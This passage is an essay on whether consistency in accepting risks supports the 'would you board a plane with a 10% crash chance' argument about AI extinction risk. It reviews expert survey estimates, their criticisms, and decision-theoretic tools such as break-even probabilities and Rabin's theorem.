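# Consistency in accepting risks as a test of reasoning about AI

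## What it means to accept a risk

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to the risks that people take or refuse elsewhere. Those who want to slow AI down ask who would board a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing, because several prominent researchers and executives put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about that level or higher. They argue that anyone who would stay off the plane should also refuse to let companies build ever more powerful AI systems. Their opponents reply that people who worry about AI overlook or tolerate other dangers of similar size, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and so do not follow their own standard. Whether either side is right to accuse the other of inconsistency depends on what it means to accept a risk. Psychologists, philosophers and regulators have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly in relation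 to nuclear power, chemicals and road traffic.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an aircraft, a reactor, a pathogen or an AI system. In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff uses the word for any activity or technology that produces a risk, and adds that hazards often bring benefits.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, counts five common meanings of "risk" and illustrates them with smoking. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be the probability of an unwanted event, as when we say that the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. Risk analysts usually mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which for smoking gives an expected number of victims. Decision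 theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities. Two people who argue over whether AI is "riskier" than flying may therefore disagree only about the word, if one means a probability and the other an expected number of deaths.

Probability is how likely a stated harm is, and severity is how bad that harm would be. A harm can be likely without being severe, as with a tail strike on a runway, which is far more likely than a crash without survivors. Severity also depends on whether the victims can recover. The UK's product safety office, OPSS, describes in its risk lexicon a four-grade severity scale that runs from injuries treatable with first aid to death and takes into account how reversible an injury is.

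Exposure is how many people meet the hazard, and how often. OPSS separates the risk per unit of exposure from the amount of exposure, and flying shows why. According to IATA (2026), the global airline trade association, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, a passenger who flies twice a year has about one chance in 2.8 million per year of being on a flight with a fatal accident. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year has about one chance in 11,000, although each flight is equally safe for both. Extinction through AI would be unusual in this respect because it would kill even people who had never used an AI system, so nobody could lower their own exposure by staying away.

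A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a given harm, above which someone forbids or declines an activity. Analysts also propose lower limits, below which a risk is too small to deserve much attention. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for lethal risks are one death per 100,000 people exposed and one per 1,000,000, and that few are above one in 10,000. A risk can easily be above one of these lower limits but below the threshold at which a regulator would ban the activity.

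### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The aviation figure is an observed frequency. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, and a passenger can start from such counts to estimate the risk of her next flight because millions of similar flights have already landed. (A plane with a ten percent chance of crashing would be roughly 560,000 times as dangerous as the average for 2021–2025.) She must still judge which flights resemble hers, since in 2025 African carriers had 7.86 accidents of all kinds per million flights and carriers from North Asia had 0.16. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few can change the rate considerably. IATA's measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, which IATA attributes to a few accidents.

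Nobody can make such a count for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His estimate is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly a person expects something. People in the field call their own number for such a catastrophe their p(doom). Axios also lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase might cover outcomes well short of extinction, so these numbers do not all measure the same thing.

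On one view, the difference between a frequency and a degree of belief should matter very little. Someone who really believes that a disaster has a 10% chance should treat it as they would treat drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten, wherever the belief came from. The plane question relies on this view, since the imagined plane has no safety record and the person asking simply stipulates the 10%. On another view, a degree of belief about an unprecedented event is too unstable to treat this way. A million more safe flights would barely change the estimate for aviation, whereas one good argument might move a person's p(doom) from 10% to 2%, or to 40%. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

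The contrast is real, but it is one of degree. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, observed that there are extensive statistics on motor accidents, that estimating the dangers of alcohol and tobacco takes complex studies, and that human judgement becomes necessary at some point even where data are plentiful. Hansson, in *From the casino to the jungle*, compares choosing with known probabilities to playing roulette and choosing with unknown ones to entering a jungle that may hold unknown dangers. He thinks life is usually more like the jungle. If he is right, refusing to act on uncertain probabilities would rule out most decisions, including most decisions about safety. It also matters who is relying on the estimate. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the danger. The experts could be wrong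 in either direction, so this point does not support either side of the AI debate.

### Three senses of acceptance

"Accepting" a risk can refer to what people do, what they say they would tolerate, or what they would be justified in tolerating. Researchers who study attitudes to risk call the preferences shown by people's choices revealed preferences and those stated in surveys expressed preferences. Whether accepting a risk is justified is an ethical question, which observation and surveys can't settle. Hansson separates this question from the others by distinguishing risks that people have accepted from risks that are acceptable.

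Driving shows how accepted, tolerated and justified risks can differ. A woman who drives to work every day on a fast road with no barrier between the lanes accepts, by her conduct, the chance of a head-on collision. She may still tell a pollster that the number of deaths on that road is intolerable, and sign a petition for a barrier. Neither her driving nor her objection settles whether the risk is justified. If a barrier would cost little, the road authority may be leaving her in danger for no good reason, even though she chooses to drive there. But if the same money would save more lives when spent on an ambulance station, the risk may be justified even though she says she won't tolerate it.

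When people have no good alternative or do not know the odds, their conduct is weak evidence that they tolerate a risk. The woman may drive because there is no bus. Survey answers are weak evidence too, because people can call a risk intolerable without giving anything up to avoid it. Drivers also impose some of the risk on pedestrians. Hansson points out that the law allows him to drive in your town although this raises the chance that he will kill you, and that a rule against every such increase would make social life impossible. So when people say that "society accepts" road deaths, they may mean that drivers drive, that the law permits it, or that the benefits are worth the deaths, and one of these can be true without the others.

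A person who uses a chatbot at work has not shown that she would tolerate a ten percent chance of extinction, since giving up the chatbot would not noticeably change that chance. Answers to the plane question show what people say they would do about an imaginary flight, while the building of AI systems depends on what companies do and governments permit. Comparing the two means comparing one group's words with another group's conduct, which may not reveal any single person who is inconsistent.

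### Accepting options

Fischhoff and his colleagues thought the phrase "acceptable risk" was misleading. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) was a critical guide to the subject for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had to decide how safe a reactor should be. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1981) argued that people accept options rather than risks in isolation. An option carries some level of risk along with its benefits and costs, and people choose it over whatever else is available.

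Suppose (the numbers are invented) that commuting by car gives a driver one chance in 10,000 of dying each year. A bus would cut this to one in 100,000 but take two hours each way, so she drives. Then a railway opens that is as safe as the bus and as fast as the car, and she sells the car. The danger of the road and her attitude to death are the same as before, but she now has a better alternative. Her earlier choice showed that she preferred the car to the bus, so it was never quite right to say that she accepted a risk of one in 10,000. Nor does that choice justify exposing her to some other risk of one in 10,000 that brings her no benefit.

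A person deciding whether to accept a risk usually has more options than accepting or rejecting it. Fischhoff illustrates this with a diagram of a car accident, which starts with the need for food and the wish to go shopping, continues through the choice of a car, the loss of control, the collision and the head injuries, and ends in death. Someone could intervene between each stage and the next, with a change in how people live, public transport, warning signs, a barrier between the lanes, seat belts or emergency medical care. Each intervention creates another option with its own level of risk, and asking only whether driving is acceptable leaves these options out.

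It is hard to decide whether to accept a risk from AI without considering the alternatives. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a flat rule against gambling with extinction, because people who will do it once for a benefit can be persuaded to do it again until the disaster arrives. Yet the post allows exceptions if AI would lower the total risk of extinction by reducing other dangers, or if the alternative were a fate worse than extinction, and both exceptions require a comparison with the alternatives. A commenter adds that for a laboratory which believes the risk is at least 10%, the decision is "all about the alternatives", since other laboratories would probably carry on if it stopped alone.

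This view does not automatically favour building AI. The same commenter thinks the risk of literal extinction from other causes is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and concludes that it makes sense to work towards a coordinated worldwide pause. A person can consistently reject a pause by one laboratory alone and support a pause by all laboratories together.

### What an inconsistency charge alleges

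An inconsistency charge has a simple form:

1. A person refuses one hazard.
2. The same person accepts another.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two.

The person must then change one of the verdicts, but the argument doesn't determine which. People who ask about the plane want their listeners to keep refusing the flight and to refuse AI as well. People who point to nuclear war want the worried person to calm down about AI, but that person could just as consistently worry more about nuclear war.

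Most of the dispute is over the third premise. The crudest way to defend it is to argue that because people accept X, and Y is a smaller risk than X, they should accept Y. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls this the sheer size fallacy. His examples, in the passages that Curry (2013) reproduced on her climate blog, include telling people to accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning. People deciding whether to accept the chemical can choose another chemical or none, but they can't choose lightning instead. Hansson concludes that a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only when the risks belong to alternatives in that same decision.

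A flight is not an alternative to building AI, so people's refusal to take a dangerous flight cannot by itself decide what to do about AI. But the comparison can test a reason that someone has given. If a person says that a ten percent chance of disaster is nothing to worry about, but would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing, she does not believe this as a general rule. If another says that no benefit could ever justify a one in ten chance of death, a single case in which he would take that chance refutes the rule. In both cases the inconsistency counts against the principle, and the person is free to offer a better one.

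A person can also reasonably accept a risk in one situation and reject what looks like the same risk in another. Hansson describes a man who checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. Someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger. He says no, and Hansson sees nothing inconsistent in the answer. The man's evidence about the revolver hasn't changed, but a mistake would now kill him, so he needs to be more certain than he would to put the gun in a drawer.

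Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, rejects the idea that every part of society should reduce risks by the same standard. Railway safety, breast cancer screening and safety at work each involve other questions, he argues, and a single calculation for all of them would override how people decide those questions. This is a fair warning against treating every difference in safety standards as a mistake. But alone it would excuse too much, because anyone accused of inconsistency could answer that the two hazards belong to different sectors. They have to say what the relevant difference is and apply it to other cases too. For example, someone who says that AI is worse than flying because passengers choose to fly should judge just as severely other risks of the same size that people have not chosen and that bring them no more benefit than AI does.

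## The argument from a plane that may crash

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, gave a presentation about AI. James Deakin recounted their main question in *The dark side of AI* (2023), a column in the Manila Bulletin. They asked whether you would still board a plane if half the engineers who made it said there was a 10% chance that everybody would go down. Deakin wrote that Harris and Raskin had spoken to the AI researchers behind the figures, but the figures match a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Later that month Harris and Raskin wrote a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They put the same question and added that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on the plane.

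The argument came back in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), traced the new "ten percent" to Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon and gave his own estimate of the risk. Axios then published a new version of the argument, in which Boeing's safety chief warns you before takeoff that the company's upcoming planes have a one in ten chance of ending in disaster and that nobody there has found a way to prevent it. A few days later, Kim Johnston asked the original question again in a letter to The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026).

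These versions differ in who gives the warning and which aircraft it concerns. In the 2023 version, half the engineers doubt the plane at the gate. In the Axios version, one official doubts a plane that nobody has built yet, which is closer to Hubinger's view. Financial Express reports in *'AI could kill all humans'* that he was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. A passenger who accepted his view could stay on today's flight and still object to the next model of aircraft.

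As a piece of reasoning, the argument runs as follows:

1. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.
2. You would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.
3. The flight and AI development do not differ in any way that matters.
4. So you should refuse AI development.

### What the experts were estimating

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences about when machines will outperform humans and how good or bad the results will be. Each respondent gets one of three versions of the question about extinction at random, as AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the method. In the broadest version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covers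 only cases where human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome, and the third covers only the next 100 years. Every respondent also divides 100% among possible long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

| Survey taken | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5%, or 10% in the version about control | 48%, for an "extremely bad" outcome |
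| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%, or 10% in the version about control | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of whom AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | 10% | 10% in the broadest version | 51%, all three versions combined |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, for 2023, the broadest version of the question had 1,321 respondents and a mean answer of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of the respondents answered the version limited to 100 years.

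Harris and Raskin spoke of extinction through our "inability to control" AI, the wording that produced the higher median. The difference between the versions is odd because any catastrophe that people cause by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, the same gap appeared in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the mention of losing control raised people's answers. With the broadest wording, the figure in the plane analogy would be 5%.

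The newest survey supports the ten percent figure better than the one Harris and Raskin used. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the broadest version of the question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and 26% of them gave a probability of at least 25%. The researchers answered 21 months before publication, so their views may have changed since.

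But these researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and asks what a non-expert should do with such a spread. A passenger who gave every engineer's estimate equal weight would use the mean, about 18%, while one who wanted the typical engineer's view would use the median, 10%. Saying that "experts put the risk at ten percent" makes the median of a very wide range sound like a shared finding.

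These researchers also aren't quite the engineers who made the plane. The survey covers authors of academic papers, and Portfolio reports that it probably under-represented people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with company staff, but it found them through its own contacts and concedes that they aren't representative. The Czech site SMARTmania described the interviews in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

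### Criticism of the surveys

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, reports several researchers' objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the standpoint of people who already expect doom, and some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations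 linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on extinction risk.

People also worry about the response rate. In a comment on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened a survey on its future, and would have answered differently from those who did.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, and only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the median, since removing them would not change it. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich's other complaint,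 that most respondents were not carrying out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely concedes this and calls the forecasts rough estimates, but she thinks they matter because they disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Estimates also depend on how people are led to think about small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers' 5% shrank by as much, it would become roughly one in 20 million, and the plane argument would fail. Grace doubts that the 5% would shrink that much, because she knows of only one such result and because a person who meant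 0.0001% would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

### What a crash stands for

Everyone on the imagined plane dies, but the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but have no say over their future. AI Impacts admits that it can't tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave separate estimates of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. His estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

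A second mismatch is that the engineers' 10% is the chance of a crash if the plane takes off, whereas AI Impacts asked for the overall chance of catastrophe, which includes futures in which governments ban or restrict the most dangerous systems. A researcher who thinks that unrestricted AI would carry a 30% risk, but that governments will probably step in, might answer 10%. A commenter on Hanania's essay makes the same point about optimistic forecasts. Kestin and Soares asked a question closer to the plane case, telling respondents to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their respondents were 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards. They attribute the high figures partly to the sort of people who attend such an event.

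Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint on their website about expressing the risk as a single number. A person might give a high probability of doom because she thinks nobody can prevent it, or because she thinks people can prevent it but won't. Refusing to fly makes sense only if she holds the second view.

A newer result adds little support for the ten percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. Developers train these models on text that probably includes the surveys and the news about them, so the models may agree only because they are repeating the best-known figure.

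### What refusing the flight reveals

Few people would board the plane, and accident records show that it would be far more dangerous than the flights they are used to. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, whose article GOOD reprinted, estimated that one passenger died for every 97.7 million boardings on US commercial airlines between 2016 and 2024. (Boeing helps to fund the university's safety centre, which says it operates independently.) A flight with a 10% chance of killing everyone aboard would be about ten million times as dangerous. The comparison with IATA's worldwide count gave a much smaller ratio, about 560,000, because IATA counts every flight on which anyone died, while the Embry-Riddle team counts passengers who died. Even at 1%, the estimate from the least worried quarter of researchers, the flight would be about a million times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

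For the same reason, refusing to board the risky plane shows very little. Suppose two flights leave for the same city at the same hour and price, and differ only in how likely they are to crash. A passenger does best to take the safer one, however much she values her life and however badly she wants to get there. Her break-even probability, the crash risk at which the two flights would be equally good for her, is then the risk of the safer flight, about one in 98 million. She would refuse a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but also one with a 1% chance or a one in 100,000 chance. Her refusal shows that she prefers the safer flight when she gives up nothing by taking it, not that 10% is too much risk to accept for something she could not get any other way.

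Someone who refuses to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing may have another flight to take, so the refusal doesn't show whether they would accept that risk without one. Boarding might be a good bet if the plane is the last one out of a town that an army is about to shell, just as patients agree to dangerous surgery for a deadlier disease. A traveller with a cheap holiday booking and no other flight would stay at home at 10%, and probably at one in a thousand, even if they cared as much about staying alive as the person fleeing or the patient.

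People who refuse a flight sometimes choose a more dangerous alternative. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that there were 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan put the figure at 1,018, but much of their increase was on local roads, so not all of those people can have been driving to places they would otherwise have flown to. The Embry-Riddle team estimates that travelling the same distance is about 626 times as deadly in a car or light truck as on an airliner. Driving would still be far safer than boarding the 10% plane, but a refusal has to be judged together with whatever replaces the flight.

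So the question for AI is whether there is a safer flight. People who use the plane argument often assume that the safer flight is the same technology later, after more work on safety. Deakin himself drew this conclusion when he called for hitting the brakes, updating the laws and negotiating a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. This assumption makes the argument more persuasive, because people no longer have to weigh a 10% risk against everything AI might bring. But the argument then depends on the claim that waiting would make AI safer, which the plane analogy doesn't support. A passenger can look up other flights, but whether a slower path to advanced AI exists depends on what rival companies and governments would do.

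### Whether the flight and AI are alike

Many of the surveyed researchers put the risk at around ten percent or more and still don't want to slow AI development. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Yet 51% put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If comparable groups answered the two questions, at least 17% of the researchers gave a risk of 10% or more and did not prefer a slower pace. Opinion may be shifting. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave his job if he didn't believe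 his work directly reduced the danger, so he would presumably see himself as a mechanic on the plane, not a passenger.

People who accept the probability but reject the conclusion must think that the cases differ somewhere. AI could bring benefits that no flight offers, including protection against other dangers. Refusing to build it might mean losing a great deal, or might achieve nothing if another company builds the same system. The passenger chooses to risk her own life, whereas AI companies would be risking the lives of people who never agreed. A crash kills the people on one plane, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A flight involves a single decision to take off, while companies and governments can change course many times before AI becomes as powerful as the pessimists expect. Airlines repeat their risk millions of times a year, but humanity may take the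 risk of an AI catastrophe only once. Aviation's long accident record has no equivalent for AI catastrophes. AI also strikes many people as stranger and harder to control than flying, which might justify extra caution or might only frighten them. Some of these differences, such as the missing consent, make AI look worse than the flight, and others, such as the benefits, make it look better.

### Arguing from the size of a risk

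Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* describes the sheer size fallacy, arguing that people should accept a risk because they accept a larger one, and its converse, arguing that they should not accept a risk because they refuse a smaller one. Anyone who moves directly from refusing the plane to refusing AI, on the ground that both carry a 10% risk, makes this converse mistake. A woman might turn down a flight with a 1% risk of crashing because a safe one leaves an hour later, then board a flight with a 10% risk the next year to escape a war. She would be refusing the smaller risk and accepting the larger without being inconsistent, so the inference can't be valid as it stands.

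Adding the premise that the cases are alike makes the argument valid. But the argument then depends almost entirely on that premise, which the 10% figure does not support.

Defenders of the plane argument can reasonably reply that extinction would kill far more people than a plane crash. On a plane with 200 people aboard, a 10% chance of a fatal crash means 20 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of human extinction means about 800 million. If 10% is too much for 200 people, it should be far too much for 8 billion. But the possible benefits also grow with the number of people, since a cure for a common disease would reach billions and a flight takes 200 people to one city. So the extra deaths strengthen the case against AI only if the benefits don't grow in proportion, or if extinction is worse than the number of deaths suggests. Many people believe one or the other, but they have to argue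 for it separately, because a passenger's refusal to board isn't evidence for either.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue without the plane comparison on their website. They write that a 5% chance of killing every human being is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. On this view, extinction is so bad that a 5% chance of it would justify a shutdown whatever the benefits of AI and whatever the alternatives. This rule concerns only extinction, and opponents can test it against cases where every option carries some chance of extinction.

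The plane question still works against someone who hears "only ten percent" and relaxes, because that person has probably not imagined what one in ten means. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The question does not work against an executive who says that the risk is 10% and that the benefits justify it, because the imagined flight leaves out those benefits. Her argument fails only if she is wrong about the benefits or about her right to take the risk for other people.

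Even if AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, it doesn't follow that anyone should accept AI. Someone might answer the plane question by pointing out that humanity has lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades, but stopping AI would not require anyone to accept more nuclear weapons. The danger from AI would be added to the danger of nuclear war.

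## Whether rational choice requires one risk threshold for all hazards

Economists and philosophers have a standard method for working out how large a risk a person should take, and it gives a different limit for almost every choice. The plane argument instead depends on a single limit, under which a ten percent risk that is too high for a flight is also too high for AI.

### The break-even probability

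Suppose an option will either go well, and leave the chooser better off than she is now by an amount G, or go badly, and leave her worse off by an amount L. If p is the probability that it goes badly, the option is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Declining leaves her where she is, which counts as 0. So she should accept when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as

p < G/(G + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. It is 10% when the loss is nine times the gain and 50% when the two are equal.

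Suppose a healthy woman expects to live another 40 years. A weekend trip by air is worth 1 unit to her, and she would lose 10 million units by dying. She breaks even if her chance of dying on the flight is about one in ten million. That limit lies between IATA's fatality-risk figures for 2024 and 2025, so going by the world average, she should have flown in 2024 and stayed home in 2025. A trip worth 2 units would have been worth taking in either year.

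Eight years later she has a disease that will kill her in 2 years. An operation would give her back the 32 years she used to expect, but she will die if it fails. She could gain 30 years or lose 2, so her break-even probability of death is 30/32, or about 94%. Even if the operation killed nine patients in ten, she would live 3.2 years on average with it and only 2 without it.

Her values have not changed between the two decisions. If 40 years of life are worth 10 million units and she values every year equally, each year is worth 250,000 units, and we can compare all her choices on one scale.

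| Her choice | Gain if all goes well | Loss if she dies | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend flight, with 40 years to live | 1 | 10,000,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| The same flight, with 2 years to live | 1 | 500,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| The operation, with 2 years to live | 7,500,000 | 500,000 | about 94% |

Her limit for the operation is more than nine million times her limit for the first flight. Even for the same weekend trip, her limit is twenty times higher once she is ill, because she has less to lose.

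The formula gives declining a value of zero, so it needs adjusting when declining is also dangerous. If she can take another flight to the same place, G and L drop out and her limit is the other flight's crash risk, as it was for the passenger in the plane argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied a version of this formula to advanced AI. Under the formula, someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10% and wants to go ahead must think the gain, compared with what would happen otherwise, is worth at least a ninth of the loss. A critic might agree that the risk is 10% but think the gain is worth only a hundredth of the loss, and so should accept a risk of at most about 1%.

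### What has to stay the same

The calculation is an example of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the chooser, and the theory requires choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the theory as a set of consistency conditions, which leaves open what people should aim at and believe.

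An outcome must have the same utility, and an event the same probability, from one choice to the next. A researcher can't put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% when she asks for regulation and at 1% when she decides where to work, unless she has learnt something in between. She can, however, accept a 10% risk in one choice and refuse a 0.001% risk in another.

These requirements do rule out some pairs of choices. Suppose a man takes a job that adds one chance in 1,000 of dying this year, for an extra $1,000, but refuses a $10 errand that carries one chance in a million of dying. Taking the job implies that his death is at most 999 times as bad for him as $1,000 is good. Refusing the errand implies that it is at least 999,999 times as bad as $10 is good. But $1,000 can hardly be worth more than 100 times as much to him as $10, since extra money usually matters less the more one has. So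 his death would have to be both less than 100,000 times and nearly a million times as bad as $10 is good.

His choices may still be consistent. Perhaps he didn't know how risky the job was, or perhaps the errand could expose him to a chemical that kills slowly, and he thinks a slow death much worse than a quick one. The slower death would be a relevant difference between the cases, and he would have to treat slow deaths as worse in his other choices too. But if he may describe every outcome as finely as he likes, he can make any pair of choices consistent, and expected utility theory then rules out none of them.

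The requirements rest on simpler rules. One is transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses apples over bananas and bananas over cherries should choose apples over cherries. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, thinks people probably break this rule in practice, but that a good deal can be said for it as a demand of rationality. None of these rules gives a reason to have one threshold for every hazard, and they don't settle how bad extinction is. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will have a far larger L than someone who counts only people now alive, and both can be consistent.

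### Where small refusals lead

So far the woman has valued every year of life equally. If the first years matter more to her than later ones, she should be more cautious about the operation. Say her utility is the square root of the years she has left. Then 32 years are worth only four times as much as 2 years, and she should have the operation if her chance of surviving is above a quarter. Her break-even probability of death falls from 94% to 75%. Expected utility theory explains risk aversion by the diminishing value of more of the same thing.

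Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, proved that explaining caution about small bets by the diminishing value of money has absurd results. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip that would lose her $100 or win her $110, however rich or poor she was. If only the diminishing value of money explains this, the next $110 must be worth no more to her than the last $100 she already has. The same is true at every level of wealth, so each further $110 is worth at most ten elevenths of the $110 before it, and winning an unlimited fortune would be worth at most 11 times her last $100. And $100 becomes at least a tenth more valuable to her with every $200 she loses, so losing $1,000 is at least 12 times as bad as losing $100. She must therefore turn down a coin flip that would lose her $1,000 or win her any sum at all.

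Many people would refuse the small bet, and almost no one would refuse the big one. Someone who would refuse only the small bet must change either her choices or her explanation of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which. She could start taking small bets, or she could attribute her caution to something other than the diminishing value of money.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply to Rabin by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that the problem he raises arises only if utility depends on a person's total wealth. If it depends on the income she gains or loses, refusing a bet at one level of wealth implies nothing about other levels. Other theorists answer that measuring gains and losses from a person's current position already abandons expected utility theory. It also makes choices depend on framing, because the same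 result can look like a gain or a loss. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks that many such framing effects can't be rational, though a rational person may still see a difference between gaining and losing. He also finds Rabin's result less troubling for one person's preferences at a single time than it first appears.

Leaving expected utility theory does not automatically remove the problem either. In *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a broad range of rival theories.

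The lesson also applies to risks that don't involve money. If a person refuses every small danger and explains that she is "just cautious", her reason may commit her to refusing large benefits she would obviously take.

### Moving money to where it saves most

The best argument for treating hazards alike starts from limited budgets. Suppose a city spends $10 million a year on each of two safety programmes. One saves 1 life a year, and the other saves 10 and could grow without becoming less efficient. If the city moves all the money to the better programme, it saves 20 lives a year instead of 11 for the same money. Anyone who cares only about the number of lives saved has to approve. By the same reasoning, a city should keep moving money between programmes until the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of lives.

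Applying the same price per life to every hazard sets a uniform standard without setting a uniform probability of harm. A regulator who followed it would leave a one in 10,000 risk in place if reducing it were too expensive, and would remove a one in ten million risk if a cheap valve were enough.

Several studies have measured how far real spending falls short of this standard. Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared 57 American programmes and found large differences in the cost of saving a life. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, gathered published estimates for 587 American interventions, from vaccinations to limits on benzene, and revised them where they could to use the same definitions. They then calculated each intervention's net cost per year of life saved. Some interventions saved more money than they cost. The most expensive,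 a limit on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

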